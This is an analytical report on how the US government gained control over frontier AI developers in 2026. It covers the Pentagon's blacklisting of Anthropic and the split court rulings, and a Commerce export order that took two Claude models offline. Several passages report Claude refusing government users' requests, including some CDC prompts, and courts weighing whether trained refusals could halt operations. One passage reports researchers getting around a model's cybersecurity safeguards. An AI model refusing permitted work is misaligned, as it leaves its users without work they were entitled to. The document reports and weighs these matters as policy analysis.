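# Quasi-nationalisation of AI companies: how governments gain control over frontier developers, and what it does to their independence

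## What quasi-nationalisation means and which decisions are at stake

Quasi-nationalisation occurs when a state gains a decisive say over some of a company's important decisions while the company stays mostly or wholly privately owned. Governments have used it on steelmakers, mortgage lenders and chip manufacturers. In 2026 the United States government began to treat the companies that build the most capable AI in a similar way. Officials chose which customers could have a new model, and a company held back a release at their request.

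A frontier developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Governments want a say in how these models are used because a model that can repair a bank's software can also find its security flaws. Early in 2026 Anthropic warned that hackers could use its Mythos model to attack critical computer networks, according to O'Brien (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*. Officials also want such models for their own intelligence agencies and armed forces, and want to keep them from rivals. Countries without a frontier developer worry that the developer's home government may cut off their access, a concern discussed in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). These pressures have led even politicians who dislike regulation to intervene. According to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), the Trump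 administration set out to be as hands-off as possible but ended up shaping who gets the strongest systems.

### Nationalisation, quasi-nationalisation and ordinary regulation

Nationalisation means the state taking ownership of a company or its assets, though lawyers often use the word more narrowly. UNCTAD's *Taking of Property* (2000), a United Nations guide to investment treaties, mostly reserves "nationalisation" for the taking of a whole industry or of all foreign property, and calls the taking of a single firm "expropriation". The guide also describes indirect takings, which come closest to what has happened in AI. In an indirect taking, the owner keeps the title but loses management, use or control of the asset, or much of its value.

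British Steel was quasi-nationalised for fifteen months before it was nationalised. Ministers began running the company in April 2025, after its Chinese owner, Jingye, said it was considering closing the last British blast furnaces that make steel from raw materials. The government took ownership in July 2026 (Kirka, 2026, *‘British Steel now belongs to the British people’*). Until then, Jingye kept its shares, but the UK Parliament's *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025* let a minister order a steel company to keep its assets in use, sign contracts, appoint officers and exercise management functions in a particular way. If managers disobeyed, or the minister thought they might, officials could enter the plant by force and do anything with those assets that the company could do. In a statement carried by the Australian news agency AAP, Jingye said it had lost all control, management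 and economic benefit in April 2025. Jingye wants compensation, so it has a reason to date the loss early, but the wording of the Act supports its claim about control and management.

Under quasi-nationalisation, it can be hard to tell who made which decision. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister invoked a law that no minister had used since 1952 against Nexperia, a chipmaker in Nijmegen. The Chinese group Wingtech had owned it since 2019, according to DutchNews' *Dutch intervene in Chinese-owned chip firm over security fears* (2025). The Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025) explained that the minister could block or reverse company decisions that might harm the firm, its future as a European business or Europe's supply of chips, while normal production continued. Separately, an Amsterdam court suspended the chief executive and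 put all but one of the shares under a trustee. The government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) insisted that board members had gone to court themselves and that the state had no part in the suspension, although the two actions looked like one takeover from outside. On that account the state gained only a veto, and the minister suspended the order after seven weeks. Even an unused veto can determine what a company does, because managers will avoid proposals they expect the minister to block.

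Ordinary regulation sets limits for every company of a certain kind and leaves each company to decide within them. According to UNCTAD, measures such as penalties for breaking a rule, taxes that are not excessive and antitrust enforcement usually require no compensation. A scheme can start as ordinary regulation and become more intrusive. A regulator that chooses a company's buyers one at a time has taken over a business decision, whatever the legal form. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order under which the government would vet the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, with participation described as voluntary. That looks like fairly light regulation. Later the same month, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers the administration had approved. Officials were approving access customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI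 to slow its next model's release*), and the framework promised in the order was still unfinished.

Some writers define nationalisation much more broadly. Kalash (2026) argues in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* that it begins with equity stakes, subsidies, dependence on government contracts, export controls and national-security vetoes, and so has already begun in AI. This definition is too broad because it covers almost every large industry. Farmers, for example, take subsidies and still choose what to plant. A veto over a product launch is a different kind of intervention from a grant, and it helps to have a word that separates them.

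### Ownership and control

Two American cases show that a government can control a company without owning shares in it, and that owning shares doesn't always bring control.

When the US government became a shareholder in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, the company described the stake as passive. The government got no board seat and no governance or information rights, and it agreed to vote with the board, with limited exceptions. The deal still affects one decision, which is whether Intel keeps its foundry business, the part that manufactures chips. The government also received a warrant, a right to buy a further five per cent of the shares at $20 each, which it can use only if Intel ceases to own at least 51 per cent of the foundry. If the shares then trade above $20, the other shareholders lose out, so management has a reason to keep the business.

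The government shaped the launch of GPT-5.6 Sol without owning any part of OpenAI. OpenAI complied with a request from the administration that it could in principle have refused, while saying publicly that it did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default. But two weeks earlier the Commerce Department had effectively banned Anthropic's strongest cybersecurity model, as O'Brien noted in the same report, and OpenAI's managers almost certainly knew about the ban. By mid-July the administration was dictating which companies could have new models from both developers, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*.

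Companies also influence governments. Singh and Reuel (2025), in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, define power as the ability of a state or an AI company to influence, constrain or enable what the other does, and they object to treating the relationship as zero-sum. States give favoured companies subsidies, chips and electricity. Companies give states surveillance tools and economic growth, and can threaten to move abroad. One contract can therefore make a developer both richer and less independent, because a company that has built its plans around government-supplied electricity or government customers has more to lose by refusing an official's request.

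### Control that grows by steps

Cheng and Katzke, two AI governance researchers, gave the gradual version of this process a name in 2024: soft nationalisation. They were arguing against predictions of a new Manhattan Project, in which Washington would gather all frontier research into a single state programme. Their case rests on four observations:

- Private American labs lead the field and will be among the first to build AI with transformative capabilities.
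- Advanced AI will have large effects on national security and the balance of power, through autonomous weapons and cyberattacks for example.
- The US government puts a very high priority on military and technological superiority, above all over China.
- It will therefore exert more and more control over the labs where national security is involved.

The final item is the conclusion. It depends heavily on the claim about American priorities, because a government content with parity would have much less reason to intervene in the companies.

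Cheng and Katzke list thirteen sets of policy levers in four groups. Management levers include monitoring, permanent government liaisons inside a lab, seats on the board and approval of senior executives. Operational levers limit what a company trains, how much computing power it uses, whom it sells to and what customers do with the model. Security levers include staff clearances, travel restrictions, classified research and a switch that would let a federal agency turn a system off. Financial levers include minority stakes, golden shares (which carry a veto over major decisions), full buyouts, special taxes and caps on profit.

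The levers in each set get progressively harsher. For customers, a government might start by asking who the main buyers are. It could then demand identity checks, require approval of significant contracts, publish lists of permitted or forbidden buyers, and finally make a state agency the only distributor. The GPT-5.6 release fell in the middle of this range, about two years after Cheng and Katzke described it.

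One reader objected that government contracts and some forms of oversight do not amount to soft nationalisation, since most American industries are subject to a good deal of regulation. Cheng and Katzke agreed that the label fits many of the individual levers badly. This weakens the framework as a way of classifying cases, though not as a forecast. Asking whether the state gained a decisive say over a particular decision avoids most of this problem. An audit meets that test if officials can use it to stop a release, but not if they can only use it to learn what a company is doing.

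In *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, published in The Cairo Review, Triolo (2026) expects the United States to escalate in stages. In the first, visibility, developers report on their models, computing clusters and incidents, and government bodies evaluate the models. In the second, conditional permission, officials get access to training runs, hold back certain deployments, restrict the release of model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model) and reserve risky abilities for trusted users. In the third, operational integration, companies run classified development streams, depend on defence contracts and direct some of their capacity as the government wishes, with priority access to hardware and power. Seizure becomes a serious option only when these measures fail, or after a crisis.

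Events have not followed this order closely. Anthropic had already put Claude into classified government systems, a form of operational integration, before its dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026. Customer approvals, a clear case of conditional permission, began in June, while the visibility scheme was still voluntary and incomplete. It makes more sense to treat the stages as levels of control than as a timetable, because a government can be closely involved in one part of a company while knowing little about another.

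### Whether the steps end in ownership

Cheng and Katzke think full nationalisation is unlikely, for three reasons. First, American policymakers have favoured private industry since the 1980s, and would expect nationalisation to damage the country's lead by removing the competition and incentives that produced it. Second, it would be very hard to carry out. Microsoft, Google and Meta were each worth more than a trillion dollars in 2024, their AI work is integrated with the rest of their business, and their shareholders would fight in the courts and in Congress. Third, the government can probably get the security it wants with less trouble by combining policy levers. Cheng and Katzke still allow for exceptions, and in one of their scenarios the state buys a biotechnology start-up outright in 2035 after its AI makes lethal viruses easy to design.

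A commenter replied that these reasons treat AI as a normal technology. If the government came to believe that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would decide the fate of civilisation, the commenter argued, officials would work out the legal and economic problems and end up with full nationalisation or something hard to tell apart from it. Cheng and Katzke answered that the US government wants only certain kinds of control, so ownership might add little. They also expected policymakers to take perhaps three to five years to become as worried as AI researchers, and to use many of the smaller levers in the meantime.

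The main question is how far fear can remove the obstacles. British Steel gives the commenter some support on the legal ones, since by Jingye's account in AAP, Parliament passed the 2025 Act within six hours. But the plant employed about 2,700 people, the government regarded the company as having no value, and a furnace stays where it is when the owner changes. A frightened legislature could transfer a frontier developer's shares and computers quite fast, but the researchers could resign, and the state might find that it had acquired much less than it wanted. Fear does not remove that problem unless the state is prepared to conscript the staff.

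Triolo lists four events that could push Washington towards operational integration or beyond it:

- A model crosses a widely recognised threshold in cyberattack, biology, autonomous research or strategic planning, especially if its own developer calls general release unsafe.
- Officials lose visibility, for instance by learning of a major training run too late.
- The armed forces come to depend on frontier models and demand assured access.
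- A geopolitical shock occurs, such as a Chinese breakthrough.

Triolo regards Mythos as an early version of the capability trigger, and Claude's presence in classified systems suggests that military dependence has at least begun. Neither has led the government to seize a lab. He expects the labs to end up like defence contractors, privately owned but with security clearances, mandatory reporting and government priority in a crisis, because a direct takeover would raise questions of compensation, liability and constitutional law that nobody could settle quickly.

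### The eight decisions

Operational independence is a company's power to make its own decisions. Breaking it into parts is one way to compare cases that involve quite different laws.

| Decision | What a company normally settles | How a government can take it over |
|---|---|---|
| Who may buy | Customers, countries, early partners | Approval of each customer; lists of barred or permitted buyers |
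| Which uses are refused | The usage policy, the contract terms on what customers may not do | Making a contract depend on dropping a restriction; licensing of particular uses |
| When a model is released | Launch date, and whether to launch in stages | Testing before release; a licence; a request to wait |
| How strong its safeguards are | What the model declines to do, and how the company monitors misuse | Compulsory tests and security standards |
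| Who may work on it | Hiring and internal access | Clearances; travel limits; in the extreme case conscription |
| What research is published | Papers, methods, model weights | Classification; export controls on research |
| Where computing power goes | The split between training, research and customers | Permits and caps; priority for government work |
| Who sits on the board and takes the profit | Directors, executives, dividends | Appointed directors; golden shares; public stakes; profit caps |

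The decisions in these rows affect one another. Whoever approves the customers also largely controls the release date, as OpenAI found. A rule against access by foreign nationals can shut out a company's own engineers as well as its buyers. Some government actions do not fit a single row. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold models back from British testers until American systems were secure, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Testers are not customers, but a company that cannot choose who examines its model has lost some control over safeguards.

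Frontier developers did not make all eight decisions alone even before governments took an interest. Investors influence the board, and a developer that rents its computers depends on the company that owns them. Amazon's cloud business reportedly alerted US officials to a weakness in one of Anthropic's models in June 2026, and The Cairo Review article suggests that cloud companies may become a kind of regulator. Any estimate of how much freedom a company lost to the state therefore has to account for how much it had before.

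It also matters whether the government wants fewer restrictions or more. In the Pentagon dispute, officials wanted Anthropic to refuse fewer uses, while in June the same administration wanted slower and narrower releases. Both interventions moved decisions from the company to the government, but someone who cares mainly about safety might welcome one and oppose the other.

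## The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic

In early 2026 the Pentagon sought a contract term that would stop Anthropic from deciding which military uses of its model, Claude, to refuse. It did not seek shares or a board seat. When Anthropic rejected the term, the Pentagon shut the company out of defence work as a risk to national security. Anthropic kept its restrictions and sued in two courts, which have ruled differently.

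### From a $200 million agreement to an ultimatum

The two sides had worked together well until then. Judge Rita Lin recounts the relationship in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in March 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, started using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Defence officials vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance. In July 2025 the department's AI office signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

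The usage policy for this work was looser than the one for ordinary customers. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, for example, but always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The D.C. Circuit appeals court's opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) gives an example of what such warfare might involve: Claude picks out a military target, decides that it meets the criteria for attack and launches the strike.

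The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and let the Pentagon and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

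A usage policy lets the developer forbid uses that the law permits. Under an "any lawful use" clause, only the law limits the customer, and the customer's own lawyers are the first to judge what the law allows. This matters most where the law is outdated or incomplete, which was Anthropic's complaint about surveillance. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, told Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the talks, that existing law did not address the surveillance of Americans that AI makes possible. Claude might also collect more about them than the user intended. On weapons, Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough, given the consequences of a mistake. That objection could lapse as models improve. The objection to surveillance is partly one of principle. Anthropic regards domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds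 Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

On 3 January US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and the operation made the dispute worse. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an account of the appeal by the independent news site Bot Mutiny, cites media reports that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, a defence software company, about the part Anthropic's technology played in the raid. Michael wrote that an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor made officials doubt whether the software would keep working. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding. According to Lin, nobody established whether the executive was asking about Claude's abilities, the law or the morality of the operation. Lin also says Amodei told the department before the blacklisting that Anthropic had no objection to the use.

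Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He also said the department had many other vendors, who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If the company refused, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, its partners and other agencies. Or the department might invoke the Defense Production Act, declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

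These threats imply contradictory things about Anthropic, because the military can hardly need a supplier that is too dangerous to use. But they make sense together as bargaining tactics, since each made refusal more damaging to Anthropic.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the department and others six months to phase it out. He also threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company did not help with the transition. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain-risk designation on X and said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could do any business with Anthropic, effective immediately. This went much further than declining to buy Claude, since read literally it barred a firm selling boots to the army from using Claude for its payroll.

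The paperwork came afterwards. Michael's four-page risk memorandum is dated 2 March, Hegseth signed formal determinations on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Later that week the department's chief information officer ordered its components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

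### What Anthropic could enforce

The effect of a refusal depends on whether the company can enforce it. With ordinary customers, Anthropic trains Claude to follow certain values and decline certain tasks, uses separate safeguards to monitor for harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and has customers agree to its usage policy.

Claude Gov lacked most of this machinery. The monitoring recorded risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the monitor could not block anything. The usage policy was, in Lin's words, "a purely contractual limit". Once Anthropic had handed the model to the department or a prime contractor, it could not read the prompts, alter the model or switch it off. To change the model's behaviour, Anthropic had to train a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers tested before approving it. If officials had used Claude for mass surveillance,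 Anthropic would probably have heard about it from a newspaper or a contractor. It could then have sued, or refused to supply the next model.

The two restrictions therefore could not have stopped an operation halfway through. This weakened the warning in Michael's memorandum that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. By the time Lin ruled, government lawyers had stopped defending that claim. They argued instead that Anthropic could build its own moral judgments into a future model before delivery, without telling the department.

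That is a more serious worry, because training does limit what a model will do. Anthropic has trained Claude not to help make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, and it trains the model on a written constitution of principles and values. The D.C. Circuit noted that restrictions inside the model had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. In 2025, for instance, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency on a fix. The episode suggests that a model's refusals can be a nuisance to a government customer, but it is a poor example of sabotage.

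A new contract clause would not solve the training problem, though, because a department that gets its "any lawful use" term still receives a model whose training it did not control, whoever the supplier is. The government's lawyers said the risk existed regardless of the department's contractual rights, which Lin took as a concession that Anthropic could not have escaped punishment by signing. The lawyers also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, meaning one whose inner workings nobody can fully inspect.

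### The two statutes

Hegseth relied on two laws against dangerous suppliers. They overlap, but their wording and procedures differ in ways that mattered in court.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A law that began as part of the 2011 defence authorisation act | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
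| The conduct | To "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | To sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| What the government may do | Exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems | Bar a supplier from an agency's contracts and related subcontracts |
| Safeguards | Consultation, written findings, an explanation to Congress | Written findings, with notice and a chance to respond, which an agency can delay if the matter is urgent |
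| Where the supplier sues | Federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit |

Under either law, the secretary must find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. One less intrusive measure was to stop buying Claude, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the handover. Notice & Comment, a blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, observed that the department had used a rarely used statute instead of ordinary procurement channels. The government conceded in California that Hegseth had no statutory basis for the ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic.

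### The California ruling

Anthropic sued in San Francisco on 9 March. Judge Lin provisionally blocked the government's actions on 26 March, and on 27 August she ruled for the company on most of its claims. She granted a permanent injunction and set aside the agency's action, according to Gellis and Masnick's *supply chain risk* posts on the technology blog Techdirt. She rejected a separation-of-powers claim and left the department free to choose another vendor.

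Lin's main finding was that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. The First Amendment stops officials from punishing a company for speaking on public matters. Once the company shows that its speech was a substantial motive, the government must prove that it would have acted the same way regardless. Lin found the motive in what officials wrote. In a post, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance and betrayal". Michael wrote in his memorandum that the risk had grown partly because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Anthropic's restrictions themselves had applied for two years, during which the department gave the company clearances and contracts.

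Government lawyers replied that the department would have assessed the same risk if Anthropic had refused privately. This has some merit, because Hegseth's ultimatum depended on whether Anthropic accepted a contract term, and nobody told Amodei to stop giving interviews. Lin answered that officials had not raised a supply-chain risk until the dispute reached the press, and that they kept negotiating in private, with apparent optimism, while denouncing the company in public. A wish for dependable software could explain removing Claude from military systems, but not why the Department of Veterans Affairs also had to suspend it or why a defence contractor could not use it for civilian work.

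Lin also held that the government should have heard Anthropic before blacklisting it. The designation damaged the company's reputation and took away its right to compete for federal work, and together those losses trigger the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process. She found no evidence of an emergency that would have justified acting before hearing the company. The memorandum also relied on a mistake about Anthropic's access to its models, which the company could easily have corrected at a hearing. Nine days earlier, the D.C. Circuit had found that Hesai, a company on a Pentagon list of "Chinese military companies", was entitled to prior notice.

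She read section 3252 as covering "covert acts or hacks" rather than a supplier's open position on contract terms, because Congress was worried about adversaries who tamper with military systems. In her view, an IT company doesn't become a potential adversary by being stubborn in negotiations. Hegseth was also required to tell Congress which less intrusive measures he had considered, but he sent six identical letters that discussed none.

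### The D.C. Circuit's answer

Anthropic's challenge to the section 4713 designation went directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. On 8 April a panel of three judges refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. The panel weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the military gets its AI during an active conflict, according to the entry for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* in Clearinghouse, a litigation database. On 25 September the same panel upheld the designation by two votes to one, in an opinion written by Judge Gregory Katsas and joined by Judge Neomi Rao.

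Katsas began with the 2018 Act, which he read to mean that a supply-chain risk exists if anyone, friend or enemy, could "manipulate" how a product is built or run and so stop it from working. In his view, the restrictions that Anthropic admits building into Claude to stop it from doing certain things fit that definition. In a passage that Bot Mutiny quotes, he accepted that Anthropic acted "with noble intentions" but said the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

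He then explained why the department could reasonably consider the risk real. Claude had refused government requests before. The parties had also argued over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an ongoing operation, which left the department unsure that the model would work when needed. That uncertainty is a problem for a commander even if everyone at Anthropic means well. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models could shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail.

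Anthropic replied that it had no back door and no remote kill switch, the argument that persuaded Lin. Katsas answered that the company reshapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version. The department could refuse the new version, but then it would be stuck with an ageing model, and it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". This is his best argument, because military users need regular upgrades and so depend on the developer's future choices as well as on the model they have already tested.

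Katsas also thought Hegseth could choose a complete break rather than look for a gentler solution throughout the supply chain. Examining each prime contractor's every use of Claude would have meant delay, expense and uncertainty.

The constitutional claims also failed. The department had sent Anthropic its supporting materials on 19 March, the company had responded, and Hegseth had denied reconsideration on 3 June. Katsas concluded that a hearing after the exclusion was enough because the department needed to move quickly. He also concluded that any mistake over the statute's own notice rule had done no harm, since Anthropic had by then made its case and lost. On free speech, he agreed that the law protects Anthropic's advocacy of AI safety, but found that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for supporting regulation.

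The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower section 3252. The different statutes explain only part of the disagreement, because both courts also applied the First and Fifth Amendments to much the same events. They disagreed partly because they were judging different actions. Lin reviewed a government-wide ban and a boycott that reached private business, both announced on social media, while Katsas reviewed a formal exclusion from one department's supply chain, after which the company had several months to object. The courts also disagreed about the government's motive. The documents suggest that officials were angry about both the refusal and the publicity. The refusal alone might well have led to an exclusion from military systems, but it seems much less likely that it would have led to the other measures.

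The America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief for the government in the D.C. case. Its senior fellow Joel Thayer agrees with Lin that the government cannot end judicial review by invoking "national security". But he argues that a company cannot expect the benefits of being embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations", and that people accountable to voters should set the terms of war. This is a good argument for letting the department choose a supplier that accepts its terms, which Anthropic never denied it could do, but it does less to justify labelling the company a security threat.

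### Henderson's dissent and the petition for rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson read the same definition differently. "Manipulate" comes at the end of a list that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and she thought those terms narrow its meaning to intentionally subversive and deceptive acts. On that reading, the Act does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that officials dislike. Katsas's reading of "any person" is stronger, since Congress chose different words from those in the older law, but Henderson's reading of "manipulate" seems stronger than his. Every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so on the majority's reading almost any of them could qualify, and who gets the label would depend mostly on the secretary's judgment.

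She also said that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to "the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". That threat would give the government close to a decisive say over usage policies throughout the industry. Officials would rarely have to carry it out, because developers with large defence revenues would see what happened to Anthropic and accept the government's terms.

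Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points when Congress's own words suggest it had other threats in mind. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had backed Anthropic in court, complained in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position.

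On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel, or the full D.C. Circuit, to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that the department skipped the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Anthropic also cites the conflict with Lin's ruling. The court had not decided on the petition by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it, because the full court has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a prediction, but the split between the courts makes a rehearing more likely. For now the section 4713 exclusion remains in force, while Lin's order blocks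 the other designation, the president's ban and the commercial boycott.

### What the blacklisting cost

Agencies quickly obeyed the president. On 27 February the General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on the platform it runs for other agencies, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude. The State Department, the Treasury and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission followed within days. The National Nuclear Security Administration issued stop-work orders to Anthropic. These agencies acted before any court could, and most of them did not use Claude for anything related to weapons.

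The commercial damage is harder to measure. One partner, whose contract with Anthropic was worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers wrote to Anthropic to ask about the ban, and several law firms suggested that defence contractors reconsider their ties to the company. The larger figures are forecasts by Anthropic, which had an interest in showing harm. It expected to lose between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, if the full set of restrictions took effect. They didn't, because Lin issued an injunction after four weeks. Government lawyers pointed to news reports that Anthropic's revenue was growing in April and June, but Lin gave these little weight because her injunction was protecting the company by then. That growth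 still suggests that a fast-growing developer can survive the loss of military customers, at least while the courts keep the rest of the market open.

Defence contractors have less protection. The surviving designation lets the department bar them from using Claude in work they do for it, and dropping a product is often easier than proving that it isn't used in that work. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. An exclusion that formally covers only the department's supply chain can therefore bring back some of the boycott that Lin struck down.

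There is also some evidence that the case discouraged people from speaking. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process. A group of 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions would chill professional debate about AI's risks. These are mostly predictions, and many people did speak up, including the former judges, retired military officers, civil liberties groups and Catholic theologians who filed briefs for Anthropic in the D.C. case. But the legal test is whether the punishment would silence a person of ordinary firmness, and the government did not dispute that it would. The companies with the most to lose may also be the least likely to explain their silence.

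Employees of OpenAI and Google, whose employers stood to gain from Anthropic's exclusion, filed a brief in the D.C. case in a personal capacity. OpenAI had announced a deal to supply AI to the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's break with the department. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff that later leaked, though he was not a neutral judge of a rival's contract. The January memorandum required "any lawful use" language in every AI contract, so on paper OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI all faced the same demand if they wanted the department's business. Anthropic's refusal kept Claude out of certain uses, but the department could look for the same services elsewhere. Employee protest may be a stronger check if it spreads across several companies, because a developer can replace a customer more easily than its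 leading researchers.

The government still wanted Anthropic's models after blacklisting the company. On 7 April Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a programme to use its new Mythos model to defend software against hackers, and gave government partners access. Amodei met senior White House officials on 17 April to discuss working together. Around the same time, according to news reports that Lin cited, the White House budget office was preparing rules to let agencies use Mythos, and NASA and the National Security Agency had begun deploying it. NASA was free to do so because Lin's March injunction had already lifted the president's ban. But the National Security Agency is part of the department that had just excluded Anthropic under section 4713. The 180-day phase-out had not yet ended, but installing a new model seems inconsistent with phasing out a supplier, and Lin noted that the government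 had offered no evidence to explain it. The department could answer that hunting for software flaws is less risky than relying on Claude in combat.

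## The export order that took two Claude models offline

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep its two newest models from foreign nationals, and within hours Anthropic switched them off for everyone. The order lasted 18 days. Anthropic had lost customers in the Pentagon dispute but could still sell Claude to anyone else, whereas this time it could not sell its best models at all.

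### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted members of Project Glasswing, its cyber-defence programme. About 200 firms had access to Mythos through the programme by then (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). Fable 5 was for the general public. When a user asks it about certain cybersecurity or biology topics, an older and weaker model, Opus 4.8, answers instead.

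Anthropic had prepared the launch with officials. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company's own staff, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards. A person close to Anthropic said the government had approved the release, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). If so, the approval did not stop the government from ordering Anthropic to suspend access three days after the release.

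Amazon researchers then found a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, and officials learned of their report. They had reason to take it seriously because Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), would neither confirm nor deny the Journal's account and said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026).

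On Friday 12 June officials called Anthropic. They gave no details and asked the company to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes, according to a source close to Anthropic cited in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026). At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, requiring it until further notice to have a licence before giving either model to any foreign national, anywhere in the world. Lutnick also threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. Both models were offline by midnight, while Anthropic's older models kept running.

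### How one letter became a worldwide shutdown

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of civilian products and technology that could also serve a foreign military. The department can do this by publishing a rule that applies to every exporter. It can act much faster by sending an "is informed" letter, in which its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of export. The requirement applies at once, without public notice or comment, and the company cannot make those exports until the department grants a licence.

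Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop American firms from selling chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). A chipmaker that receives one can stop shipping to those buyers and carry on with the rest of its business. The letter to Anthropic instead covered everyone who was neither an American citizen nor a permanent resident. It could cover people living in the United States because the "deemed export" rule treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export to that person's home country.

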